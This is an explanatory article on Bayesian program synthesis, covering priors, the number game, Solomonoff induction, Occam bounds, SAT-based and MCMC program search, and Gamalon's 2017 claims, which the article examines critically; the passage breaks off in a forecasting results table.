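# Bayesian program synthesis: learning from few examples, and how far AI systems can teach themselves

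## What is Bayesian program synthesis?

Bayesian program synthesis is a family of machine-learning methods in which a computer learns programs from data. The learner starts with a space of candidate programs. It weighs each one by how plausible it was before any data arrived and how well it accounts for the data, and it updates the weights as more data comes in. In its full form, the method keeps a weighted collection of programs instead of only the best one, and the spread of the weights shows how uncertain the learner should be. Deep learning, the dominant approach in artificial intelligence, stores what it learns as millions or billions of numbers in a network, and setting those numbers from scratch usually takes many examples. Learning programs is appealing mostly because of the hope that a handful of examples will be enough and that people will be able to read the result.

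### Guessing a rule from two examples

A program synthesiser is software that takes a description of what a program should do and searches for a program that does it. In inductive synthesis, the description is just a set of inputs with their outputs. Suppose someone tidying a column of names in a spreadsheet changes "Alan Turing" to "Turing" and "Grace Hopper" to "Hopper" by hand. The synthesiser has to work out the rule and apply it to the rest of the column.

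"Keep the last word" is the most obvious rule that fits the examples, but "keep the second word" also fits, and so does "keep the last six characters", because both surnames have six letters. For "John von Neumann", these rules give "Neumann", "von" and "eumann" respectively. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a set of MIT lecture notes, separates finding any program that matches the examples from knowing whether it is the one the user wanted. In his more extreme example, a synthesiser is given only that factorial(6) = 720, and an enormous number of functions return 720 when given 6.

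One remedy is to shrink the language. A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small programming language built for one kind of problem. For the column of names, it might contain "split at the spaces", "take the nth word", "take the last word", "take the last n characters" and very little else. Solar-Lezama describes a small language for handling lists in which the shortest program that turns the numbers 1 to 8 into 8 to 1 also correctly reverses any other list, so a single example is enough. In a general language such as Python, infinitely many programs could match that example. But if the DSL cannot express a rule, the synthesiser will never find it, however many examples the user supplies. Somebody also has to design the DSL, which builds in a good deal of human knowledge before the user supplies any examples.

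Even a narrow DSL leaves several rules standing in the spreadsheet case, and this is where Bayes' rule comes in. The *prior* is a program's plausibility before the data. The *likelihood* is the probability that the program gives to the data. The *posterior* is the program's plausibility afterwards, and it is proportional to the product of the other two:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program)

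Take five candidate rules, with priors invented for the purpose:

| Rule | Prior | Fits Turing? | Fits Hopper? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last word | 0.40 | yes | yes | 0.500 |
| Keep the second word | 0.30 | yes | yes | 0.375 |
| Keep the last six characters | 0.10 | yes | yes | 0.125 |
| Drop the first five characters | 0.10 | yes | no (leaves a space) | 0 |
| Always write "Turing" | 0.10 | yes | no | 0 |

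Each of these rules either reproduces the examples or doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. The priors of the rules that reproduce the examples add up to 0.80, and dividing each of those priors by 0.80 gives the posterior. A system that kept only the most probable rule would write "Neumann" for "John von Neumann" without showing any doubt. If it kept the whole table, it would give "Neumann" a probability of one half and "von" more than a third, which is a good reason to ask the user before going on. If the user then supplied "Neumann", the first rule in the table would have a posterior probability of 1.

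Real data is messier than this, because people forget to make a correction or make it wrongly. A probabilistic program can allow for these mistakes because it makes random choices as it runs, which defines a probability distribution over data. For example, a program might keep only the last word of a name 95% of the time and leave the name unchanged the other 5%. It gives the two correct edits a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If the user forgot to edit a third name, this probability is multiplied by 0.05 instead of by zero, so one mistake no longer eliminates the right rule.

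Running a probabilistic program forwards produces data, and inference works backwards from the data to whatever produced it. Hayes (2015), in *Programs and Probability*, compares inference to medical diagnosis, where the conclusion depends on both how often a disease causes the observed symptoms and how common the disease is. Ghahramani's (2015) *Nature* review, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence*, treats probabilistic modelling as a framework for understanding learning in general. Most people who use probabilistic modelling write the model themselves and let the computer infer some unknown quantities in it, such as the 95 in the example above. In Bayesian program synthesis, the computer must also infer the program's code.

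### Three uses of similar names

Used broadly, the term covers every method that infers programs from data by Bayes' rule. Three narrower uses cause most of the confusion.

Bayesian Program Learning, or BPL, is a model of handwritten characters that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in *Science* in 2015. It represents a character as a small program for drawing it, made of pen strokes, and it could recognise a new character after a single example. Its designers built most of the components by hand and used drawings from other alphabets to fit the probabilities, so the computer did not invent the form of the model. Pavlus reports in *Sight-Reading Software* that Lake wanted computers to learn concepts they could apply to many different tasks beyond handwriting.

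The formal sense, "Bayesian synthesis of probabilistic programs", comes from a 2019 paper by Feras Saad and colleagues. The computer receives a table of data and a DSL for statistical models, and infers which probabilistic programs in that DSL could have generated the table. This sense matches the definition at the start most closely, because the output is a distribution over programs.

In 2017, the start-up Gamalon called its own technology "Bayesian Program Synthesis", usually with capitals. Its founder also used the name of Lake's model, telling a TED audience that "we call our way of doing this Bayesian program learning" (quoted in Feldman, 2017, *Startup Unveils Machine Learning Products Based on Novel Approach to AI*).

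### Where the idea came from

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting how a sequence will continue by considering all the programs that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. This was a mathematical method that nobody could run. People who tried to get computers to write programs from examples mostly used other methods, under names such as inductive programming and programming by example.

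Solar-Lezama traces that effort back to Patrick Winston's work at MIT in 1970 on learning descriptions from examples. Pygmalion, a system from the mid-1970s, could record and replay what a user did on screen, but it did little to solve the problem of generalising from one demonstration to the next case. Around the same time, Summers tackled this problem directly with a pattern-matching algorithm that could recover loops but broke easily. In the 1990s Tessa Lau brought machine learning ideas into the field, but the excitement died down again once it became clear that the methods did not work well enough to be practical. The modern wave began with FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that does roughly what the spreadsheet example above describes.

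Most of this work involved searching for one program that fitted the examples, with little use of Solomonoff's weighing of alternatives. Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein combined the two in a 2010 paper, *Learning Programs*. They put a prior over programs and shared it across related tasks, so a subroutine that was useful in one text-editing task became more probable in the next.

Meanwhile, another group of researchers was building languages for writing probabilistic models. In a language such as Church (2008), the user describes how the data might have arisen, and a general inference engine can, in principle, work out the probable explanations. O'Reilly's *What is probabilistic programming?* called Church the most ambitious language of its kind but said it might not be the most practical option until the engine and tools matured. In 2013 DARPA, the US defence research agency, began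 funding a four-year programme in the area. According to the World Economic Forum's *A breakthrough in programming for artificial intelligence* (2015), MIT researchers were soon using programs of fewer than 50 lines to tackle some standard computer-vision tasks.

People still wrote those models themselves. Venture shows a step towards models that a computer writes. O'Reilly's *Introducing model-based thinking into AI systems* presents the language as a tool for programs that create, transform or analyse other programs. The same piece warns that inference does not become automatic once the model exists. For hard problems, the user still has to provide some guidance on how to search.

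Since about 2023, large language models have changed how systems search for programs, because they can suggest candidates in ordinary languages such as Python. Many systems that use them this way test and revise programs without computing a posterior, so they are closely related to Bayesian program synthesis but are not strictly examples of it.

### Gamalon's claims, and what became of them

The phrase "Bayesian program synthesis" reached a wider public on 14 February 2017, when Gamalon, a company based near Boston, came out of secrecy with two products. Its founder, Ben Vigoda, had earlier started Lyric Semiconductor, which made chips for probability calculations and was bought by Analog Devices in 2011. According to Feldman, Gamalon had $7.7 million in DARPA research contracts and $4.5 million from investors. The products were fairly mundane. Gamalon Structure turned free text, such as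 a manufacturer's description of a television, into tidy database rows, and Gamalon Match linked rows that described the same thing.

Gamalon's claims were much bolder. According to Feldman, the company said that its method ran 100 times faster than conventional deep learning and gave more accurate results, and that someone with a laptop and a handful of good examples could build a model in minutes. *Startup pairs man with machine to crack the 'black box' of neural networks*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports the claim as a 100-fold gain in efficiency over Google's TensorFlow, "in at least some cases". This comparison is hard to interpret because TensorFlow is a software library for building neural networks of all sizes and for many purposes, and we aren't told which network Gamalon had beaten, on what data, or at what level of accuracy.

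The company also claimed that its software adjusted its own models. Knight (2017) gives the fullest account of this in *AI Software Juggles Probabilities to Learn from Less Data*, in *MIT Technology Review*. A probabilistic program could work out from a few examples that cats very probably have ears, whiskers and tails. As more examples arrived, the system would rewrite the code behind the model and adjust the probabilities. Vigoda showed Knight a drawing app that recognized a triangle on top of a square as a house, even if the sketch looked unlike any earlier one. Vigoda stressed to *The Christian Science Monitor* that people could open the trained model, read it, and add a rule of their own, such as that no cat has a horn, which nobody can do by adjusting billions of numbers in a network.

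Some of the press made much stronger claims than Knight did. Engadget's *AI is learning to speed read* (2017) presented it as a convenience that, because the system could adjust its own models, "you don't need constant human oversight in case circumstances change". Proto Thema went further with the headline *New AI can write and rewrite its own code to increase its intelligence* (2017). In Knight's account, the code that changes is the model of cats or of product names. He doesn't describe the system rewriting the code that does the learning.

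Lake, who was not involved in the company, told The Christian Science Monitor that the approach was "very interesting, but difficult to assess without knowing the details". He thought it was a promising way to put prior knowledge into machine learning, and expected it to work alongside deep learning. Perhaps the sharpest criticism came from a reader called akakaak, in the comments under Slashdot's *AI Software Juggles Probabilities To Learn From Less Data* (2017). This reader argued that it is a mistake to contrast neural networks that need a lot of data with Bayesian programs that need little, because the amount a learner needs depends on how much structure it starts with. A network already trained on other images may need few pictures of cats, and a Bayesian program that starts from very simple building blocks may need many. Built-in structure can also be wrong, in which case the system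 will consider only wrong possibilities, however carefully it reasons.

A public benchmark would have helped to settle this, but it is unclear whether Gamalon ever published one. Neither the launch coverage nor the company's May 2018 announcement cites any. In the announcement, Gamalon reported a $20 million funding round led by Intel Capital and described its technology as "Idea Learning", without using the words "Bayesian program synthesis". As evidence, it cited a customer, a manager at the communications firm Avaya, who said the software had taken his team from auditing 40 or 50 resellers once a year to 30 or 40 every quarter.

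The 2018 product also relied on people more than the 2017 headlines had suggested. Xconomy's *Intel Leads $20M Investment in Transparent A.I. Startup Gamalon* explains that the system flagged text it did not understand, and a user then edited a decision tree to show where the new material belonged. By that account, human correction was part of how the software learned.

Sources on what happened after that are sparse. By January 2026 Vigoda was running Product Genius AI, which sells personalised shopping feeds to online stores, according to the company's *Product Genius Announces Faster, Smarter, Revenue Creation AI for Commerce* (2026). The announcement makes a familiar promise of learning "in minutes not months" and traces the technology to $35 million of DARPA research, but doesn't mention Gamalon or Bayesian methods. That sum is far above the $7.7 million of DARPA contracts in the 2017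 coverage, though later contracts might explain the gap. RankmyAI (2026), a directory of AI tools, lists Gamalon as a product of Product Genius. Another directory, The Org's *Ben Vigoda*, lists him as still in charge of Gamalon and no longer at Product Genius, which contradicts the announcement. Gamalon probably became Product Genius or was folded into it, but this is an inference from weak sources.

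Gamalon's launch raised three questions that matter for the whole field, and the company's record is not enough to answer them. How few examples are enough, if we count the knowledge that people built in beforehand? How far can a system that writes its own models keep teaching itself? How much control can people keep over models that continue to change after they were last checked?

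## Why can a few examples be enough?

A few examples can identify one program if the learner starts with a much higher probability for some programs than for others, and if the right program gives the examples a much higher probability than its rivals do. Bayes' rule multiplies these two probabilities, called the prior and the likelihood. In the spreadsheet example, every likelihood was 1 or 0, so the examples could eliminate programs but not rank the ones that remained. Many programs give the data a probability between 0 and 1, so an example that fits two programs can still favour the one that makes it more probable.

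The prior usually favours short programs, partly because there are fewer of them. There are about a million strings of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40 bits. Since all the priors together can't exceed 1, the average 40-bit program must have a prior of one in a trillion or less. The prior can also favour programs with short English descriptions. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) pairs each candidate program with a description in words and gives shorter descriptions a higher prior.

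### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Joshua Tenenbaum, one of the designers of BPL, used a guessing game to study how people learn from so few examples. He asked people to imagine a short program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw a few numbers picked at random from those it accepts, and guessed which others it would accept. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people overwhelmingly chose powers of two, although "even numbers" also fits all four numbers.

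Suppose that these two rules are the only candidates and that "even numbers" starts out 8 times as plausible as "powers of two", a figure invented for illustration. Someone picking at random from the 50 even numbers in the range has a 1 in 50 chance of picking 16, while someone picking from the six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) has a 1 in 6 chance. Each example that fits both rules therefore multiplies the odds in favour of powers of two by 50/6, or about 8.3.

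| Examples so far | Probability under "even numbers" | Probability under "powers of two" | Odds, powers to evens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1 to 8 |
| 16 | 1/50 | 1/6 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 1/2,500 | 1/36 | 8.7 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 1/125,000 | 1/216 | 72 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/6,250,000 | 1/1,296 | 603 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64, 10 | 1/312,500,000 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Tenenbaum called this the size principle. When two hypotheses both fit, each new example favors the smaller one, and its advantage grows exponentially. If the rule were "even numbers", four random picks would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries. The same principle applies to programs that produce things instead of accepting them. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* measures a program's size by counting the distinct outputs it can produce, so a program that can draw only ten figures gives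 each of them a higher probability than a program that can draw a thousand.

The last row of the table is rather brutal. One number, 10, wipes out a lead of 600 to 1. Now allow for noise: suppose that 5% of the time the person choosing the examples slips and picks any number from 1 to 100. After the first four examples, powers of two lead by about 550 to 1. The number 10 now has a probability of 0.0005 under "powers of two" and 0.0195 under "even numbers", so it cuts the lead by a factor of 39, to about 14 to 1. The learner treats 10 as a probable slip. If 22 came next, "even numbers" would move ahead by nearly 3 to 1. (People can also ignore a stray number that turns up late, as Piriyakulkij and colleagues note.)

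All this depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked numbers from the whole range and reported whether the program accepted each one, then four "yes" answers for 16, 8, 2 and 64 would leave the odds at 8 to 1 in favour of "even numbers", because both rules predict four "yes" answers. The learner would need a "no" for some other even number to favour the other rule. The spreadsheet user is in a similar position. The names are already in the column and the rule only has to turn them into surnames, so the examples don't change the relative odds of two deterministic rules that both get them right. The learner has to rely more on the prior in that kind of problem.

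The size principle cannot work alone either. After the single example 16, the smallest hypothesis that fits is "only the number 16", which gives the example a probability of 1. A learner with no prior would choose it and never generalise. Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses, made up of mathematical properties such as odd, square or prime, and every run of consecutive numbers. He gave half the prior probability to each group, and among the runs he favoured those of medium length. The model scored a new number by adding the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that included it.

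This averaging explains why people are unsure after one example and confident after four. Given only 16, Tenenbaum's participants rated 8 as slightly more likely to belong than 9, and 17 as more likely than 87. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favoured numbers close to the examples, because many overlapping runs fit about equally well. The full model matched their ratings closely (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). R² was 0.74 without the size principle and 0.47 for a learner that always chose the smallest hypothesis that fit.

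There were only eight participants, though, and more recent results are mixed. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a public dataset with 255 sets of examples and measured how far each version of the model was from human answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The standard model scored 0.36, and removing the size principle gave 0.33, which is no worse. Keeping only the most probable hypothesis gave 0.60, and dropping the prior and choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood gave 0.66. So there is better evidence that people use a prior and consider several hypotheses than that they follow the size principle. This may be partly because some of the sets contain just one example, and the size principle has more effect when there are more examples.

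Bazigaran and Sohn also tested o1-mini, an OpenAI model since superseded, and the version without a prior best matched its responses. Given one number, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number.

### Solomonoff's prior

The 8 to 1 starting odds in favor of "even numbers" were made up. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal gives a general rule for setting such odds. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the program for "even numbers" is three bits shorter than the one for "powers of two", it starts out 2³ = 8 times as plausible.

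To predict the next bit in a sequence, the learner takes all the programs whose output begins with the bits seen so far, and compares the total weight of those that continue with 0 to the total weight of those that continue with 1. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string of ten zeros. A two-line Python loop prints zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones also needs a counter. That makes it longer and gives it less weight, so the learner predicts another zero.

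This prior limits the learner's total error. Suppose a program of *k* bits generates the sequence. The program starts with a weight of 2^−k and keeps it, because it predicts every bit correctly. The learner therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of at least roughly 2^−k, however long the sequence gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities the learner gave to each correct bit in turn, so if the learner gave fifty-fifty odds about *k* times, it would have to be almost certain of every remaining bit. More generally, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) explains that the probabilities the learner puts on the wrong bits add up to at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant, even over infinitely many predictions. For a 100-bit program, that is about 69 plus the constant. Solomonoff later proved a similar result for sequences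 that are partly random. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the complexity of the true distribution bounds the total squared gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones.

Here *k* measures a program for the entire sequence, even if the learner only needs to predict part of it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of training a classifier to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule should be easy to learn, but the films are very complicated, and the limit on errors in the standard guarantee depends on the complexity of both. They prove that the sum of the *squared* errors on the labels alone stays within a limit that depends on the classifier's length, provided its running time is also limited. The sum of the unsquared errors can keep growing forever, though very slowly, even when the right label is always 0. This weaker guarantee is the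 relevant one for most program synthesis, which predicts outputs from inputs that someone else supplies.

Nobody can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because it requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. A real system can stop searching after a fixed time and use the programs it has found. A longer search gets closer to the ideal weights, but the system can't in general tell how close it has come.

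The method also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. However, any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter of fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that the number of prediction errors also changes only by a constant, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

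With only a few examples, though, the constant can matter more than anything else. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, it can add nearly 700 to the limit on total error. That is trivial over a billion predictions, but it makes the guarantee useless over four. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, the learner is not guaranteed to make fewer than *m* errors in its first *m* predictions. Neth shows that one can design a language in which "zeros, then ones" is shorter than "all zeros", and a learner using it could expect a 1 after the ten zeros.

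The number game shows the same effect on a small scale. In the original language, the odds between "powers of two" and "even numbers" were nearly level after the learner saw 16. In a language where "powers of two" is three bits *shorter* than "even numbers", they would be 67 to 1 in favour of powers. After all four examples, the odds would be about 600 to 1 in the original language and 39,000 to 1 in the other, and the learner would make practically the same predictions in both.

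### The Occam bound

Someone who has found a program that fits all the examples wants to know how often it will be wrong on new ones. A result called the Occam bound gives an answer that doesn't depend on the prior being right. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use this version:

error ≤ (ln(1/prior) + ln(1/δ)) / N

Here *N* is the number of randomly chosen examples, the error is the fraction of new inputs from the same source that the program gets wrong, and δ (delta) is the chance that the guarantee fails because the examples were unrepresentative.

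A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs will pass *N* random tests with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). When a learner searches through a million programs, any of the bad ones could pass by luck, and the probability that at least one does is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. To keep that sum within a total risk δ, each program is allowed a share of δ in proportion to its prior. Setting e^(−εN) equal to prior × δ and solving for ε gives the formula. Long programs are treated more strictly because there are so many of them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests that reasoning of this kind comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor.

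For a program with a prior of 2^−20 that fits 500 examples, with δ at 0.05, the logarithms are 13.9 and 3.0, and their sum divided by 500 gives a limit of about 3.4%. With a prior of 2^−40, the limit rises to about 6.1%, and bringing it back to 3.4% would take roughly 910 examples in total.

With only four examples, the limit for the 20-bit program is about 420%, which guarantees nothing. The bound explains why short programs tend to carry over to new cases, but it doesn't explain how anyone can learn "powers of two" from four numbers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) stresses that the bound works with any prior, even one that leaves out the true hypothesis. A bad prior only makes the bound looser, though the learner does have to fix the prior before seeing the examples. The 600 to 1 in the number game is a much stronger conclusion from much less data, but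 it depends on the prior and on an assumption about how someone picked the numbers, so we should believe it only as far as we believe both.

Noise also makes the guarantee weaker. Wilson gives a version for programs that get some of their examples wrong:

error ≤ error on the examples + √((ln(1/prior) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

With the same 20-bit prior and 500 examples, the square root is about 13%. Under this bound, a program that is wrong on 2% of its examples could therefore be wrong on up to about 15% of new cases.

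### When the prior is wrong

In the number game, we can calculate how many examples a prior can replace. Each example that fits both rules shifts the odds toward "powers of two" by a factor of 8.3, or about three bits. If "powers of two" had started out a million times less plausible than "even numbers", rather than 8 times, the learner would have needed seven examples to favor it instead of one. Whoever designed the language or chose the prior supplied the information that those extra examples would have carried.

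Telling two rules apart takes many more examples when the rules are nearly the same. Suppose the true rule is "powers of two, except 32". This rule has five members instead of six, so each example favours it by a factor of only 1.2. If it starts out a thousand times less plausible than plain "powers of two", it needs 38 examples to catch up. For most of that time, the learner would confidently accept 32. Tenenbaum found something similar in experiments with rectangles, where the hypotheses overlap heavily. Learning the exact boundaries took about 50 examples.

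Now suppose the language has no way to express exceptions. The true rule then has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero whatever the examples are. Every new example still fits "powers of two" and raises the odds against "even numbers", so the learner becomes more certain of a wrong answer. The examples would not reveal the mistake unless someone asked about 32.

However, asking questions doesn't always solve the problem. Chan and Cotterell study a system that chooses which inputs to ask about. They limit how many questions it needs and prove when it will fail. They treat programs that agree on all the test inputs as one group, and show that the system returns the wrong group exactly when some group with a higher prior than the right one fits every answer received. They used language models as the prior and found that this failure was common. For all six models they tested, all with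 at most 32 billion parameters, the group with the highest prior was correct far less often than its probability implied.

One remedy is to give unlikely programs a low prior probability without ruling them out. Wilson recommends this "soft" preference instead of a narrow language. In one demonstration, he fits curves using polynomials with terms up to the 15th power, with a penalty that grows for the higher powers. This does as well as or better than both a simple quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial, whether the data are few or many and whether the true curve is simple or complex. The flexible model uses its extra terms only when the data support them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the related theoretical point that learning is possible even with infinitely many hypotheses, as long as the prior puts enough weight on the kind of structure that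 real data have.

But no computer can keep every possibility open. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 with an argument that Neth reproduces. For any prior that a computer can calculate, a program can run the learner, check at each step which bit the learner gives the higher probability, and write down the other one. The learner never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Neth adds that two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior can rule out different sequences, so more data isn't guaranteed to ever bring them into agreement. The sequences in Putnam's proof are contrived and rarely come up in practice, where the trouble comes from ordinary exclusions, like a language that can't express "except 32".

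A wrong prior can do lasting damage even when it excludes nothing, if the learner's own actions determine what data it sees. Leike and Hutter show this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior to choose its actions. They construct a prior that gives some weight to every computable environment, but a great deal to one in which any departure from a particular course of action brings zero reward forever. As long as AIXI expects a tolerable reward from that course, it sticks to it and never gets the evidence that departing is safe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can ease this problem, but it requires the agent to try actions that look bad under its current beliefs.

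## How does the system find a program and revise it as data arrive?

The spreadsheet example had only five candidate rules, so we could add up the priors of the ones that fitted and divide each by their total. In a real language, the total is the sum of prior times likelihood over every program, and most DSLs allow infinitely many, so a practical system has to approximate the posterior using the programs it finds. Search methods differ in how they look for programs and in what they guarantee about the ones they miss.

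### Listing programs and sampling with a solver

Enumeration is the simplest method. The system tests programs from highest prior probability to lowest. If any mismatch with the examples rules a program out, the first program that fits is also the most probable one given the examples. The system can also calculate an upper limit on the posterior probability of the programs it hasn't tested. Suppose the fitting programs found so far have a total prior of 0.03, and all the untested programs have a total prior of 0.01. Even if every untested program fit, together they would have a posterior probability of 0.01/0.04, or one quarter.

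Unfortunately, each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. At a million tests per second, a computer would get through the 20-bit programs in about a second, the 40-bit programs in 13 days and the 50-bit programs in 36 years. Drawing programs at random from the prior is no better. Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, in *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning*, describe text-editing problems where the programs that fit have a prior probability of 2^−50 or less, so random draws at the same speed could take decades to hit one. (Despite the title, their paper isn't about the BPL model of handwriting.)

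Their own method, published in 2016, uses a SAT solver, which is software that searches for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of logical constraints. A person first writes a *sketch*, a template for the programs the system may consider, and the variables record which option a program takes at each point in the template. Some of the constraints require the program to turn each example input into the right output. The solver can rule out huge groups of programs without running them one by one. However, it returns the matching programs in an arbitrary order, so you can learn little about the posterior from the first hundred.

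To get a representative sample, Ellis and colleagues first add spare variables to the problem. A shorter program leaves more of these variables free to take either value, so it has more entries in the list of solutions. Each bit shorter a program is doubles its number of entries, which matches Solomonoff's prior. Next, they add random parity constraints, each of which requires an even number (or an odd number) of the variables in a random subset to be true. Each entry has a one in two chance of meeting a constraint, so ten constraints cut a list of 10,000 entries to about ten. The solver lists the remaining entries and the system picks one at random.

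This would still be hopeless if the shortest program were 2^50 times as probable as the longest, because the list would need at least 2^50 entries for the shortest program alone. So the system treats every program above a certain length as if it were exactly that length, then corrects for this by throwing most of the long ones away. It keeps a program five bits over the limit only once in every 32 times it comes up. Without this approach, the sampler produced nothing within an hour on any of the 19 text-editing problems. With it, a sample took between 21 and 84 seconds on average, depending on the number of examples. Recursive sorting routines took much longer, at 8 to 26 minutes per sample.

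Given the single example of "1/21/2001" becoming "01", the sampler returned programs that take the last two characters, take everything from the last 0 onwards, or always write "01". Its first prediction was about as accurate as that of a system that simply chose the shortest program, but when it could offer the user several predictions, the right one was among them more often. The method needs a handwritten sketch, and it works poorly for numerical routines because the solver needs everything in logical form. In the experiments, no problem had more than about ten million programs that fitted the examples.

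### Changing one program at a time

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts with one program, proposes a random change, and either accepts the change or keeps the old program. It requires only that we can run a program and calculate how probable the program makes the data. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) uses MCMC to write models of data that change over time.

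Their DSL has five basic patterns: a constant, a linear trend, smooth variation, a repeating cycle and random noise. Expressions can add two patterns, multiply them or switch from one to the other at a change point. "Linear + periodic" describes a trend with a seasonal cycle on top, while "linear × periodic" describes seasonal swings that grow over time. Each expression specifies how closely the values at any two times are related. This defines a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, which supplies the likelihood.

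A random grammar generates the expressions and also serves as the prior. It produces each of the five basic patterns with probability 0.14, "add" or "multiply" with probability 0.135 each, and a change point with probability 0.03. After producing an operator, it repeats the process for each of the two expressions the operator joins. "Linear" therefore has a prior probability of 0.14, while "linear + periodic" has a prior probability of 0.135 × 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.0026. The grammar also randomly draws the numbers in each expression, such as the length of a cycle.

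We can draw an expression as a tree, with operators at the branching points and basic patterns at the ends. One step of the search goes like this:

1. Pick a node of the tree at random, with every node equally likely.
2. Cut off that node and everything below it.
3. Use the grammar to grow a new subtree in its place.
4. Calculate the probability of the data under the old and new expressions.
5. Accept the new expression with the probability below, and otherwise keep the old one.

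P(accept) = min{1, (nodes in old tree / nodes in new tree) × (new likelihood / old likelihood)}

Suppose the current expression is "linear + periodic", which has three nodes if we leave out the numbers. The algorithm picks "periodic" and grows a five-node subtree in its place, so the new tree has seven nodes. If the new expression makes the data 10 times as probable, the formula gives 3/7 × 10 ≈ 4.3, which is above 1, so the algorithm always accepts the change. If it makes the data only half as probable, the formula gives 3/7 × 0.5, and the algorithm accepts about 21% of the time. Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a mediocre program when every small change makes it worse.

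The 3/7 corrects for the unequal chances of picking the node to make the change and to undo it. The algorithm picks a particular node in a three-node tree one time in three, but to undo the change it has to pick the same position in a seven-node tree, which happens one time in seven. The 3/7 isn't a penalty for complexity, which comes from the prior. The prior doesn't appear in the formula because the grammar already proposes long expressions less often, which accounts for the prior exactly.

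*Time Series Structure Discovery via Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Schaechtle, Saad and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method that used the likelihood ratio alone. If the algorithm picks nodes uniformly, leaving out the node counts makes it visit seven-node expressions too often, by a factor of 7/3, relative to three-node ones.

The 2019 paper proves that its algorithm is sound, meaning that as the number of steps grows without limit, the probability of ending on a given expression approaches that expression's posterior probability, wherever the search began. But the theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. The proof relies on the algorithm being able to get from any expression to any other in one step, by picking the top of the tree and regrowing everything. If the right expression has a prior of 2^−50, it would take about 2^50 attempts to produce it this way.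 The guarantee also applies only to the posterior within the DSL.

The time needed varied widely. Predictions for two series with 150 and 180 observations stopped improving after about 10 seconds. Two others, with 240 and 400 observations, took about 1,000 seconds, and predictions for a series of 1,000 temperature readings were still improving when the run ended. The main reason is that the time needed to calculate the likelihood grows with the cube of the number of observations, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. Complicated patterns also need longer expressions, which take longer to find.

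### The airline passengers

Saad and colleagues demonstrate the 2019 method on a classic dataset, the number of international airline passengers each month from 1949 to 1960. Passenger numbers rise over the years, peak every summer and fall every winter. The system draws 60 programs from the grammar and repeatedly modifies each one, alternating between changing its structure and changing its numbers.

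The system finds the probability that the series has a periodic part or a change point by counting how many of the 60 programs contain either one. Here 58 did, which gives a probability of 0.97. Of the 60 programs, 95% had a periodic part, 95% had a linear trend and only 22% had a change point. All 60 also contained random noise, but only because the code that generates the programs adds it to every one.

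These percentages come from only 60 programs, so another run could easily differ by a few points. As a broader check, the researchers looked for trends, cycles and change points in five real series and a flat line. If we count a feature as present when more than half the programs contain it, the method was right in every case.

Keeping many programs also helps with prediction. Schaechtle and colleagues generated 50 data points from a "linear + periodic" model and found that the most probable expression was wrong because it treated the periodic component as noise. The correct expression ranked second. Averaging the predictions of all the expressions gave a better fit than the most probable one alone.

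The 2019 paper compares its forecasts with those of five other methods on seven series. In the table, 1.00 is the smallest error any method achieved on a given series, and 2.00 is twice that error. ARIMA is a standard forecasting method in economics, and a hidden Markov model describes a series as switching between unseen states.

| Series | Bayesian synthesis | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|
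| Temperature | 1.00 | 1.30 (linear regression) |
| Airline passengers | 1.00 | 1.32 (ARIMA) |
| Call-centre activity | 1.00 | 2.26 (hidden Markov model) |
| Mauna Loa | 1.00 | 1.09 (ARIMA) |
| Radio sales | 1.00 | 1.19 (hidden Markov model) |
| Solar | 1.47 | 1.00 (ARIMA) |
| Wheat | 1.50 | 1.00 (linear regression) |

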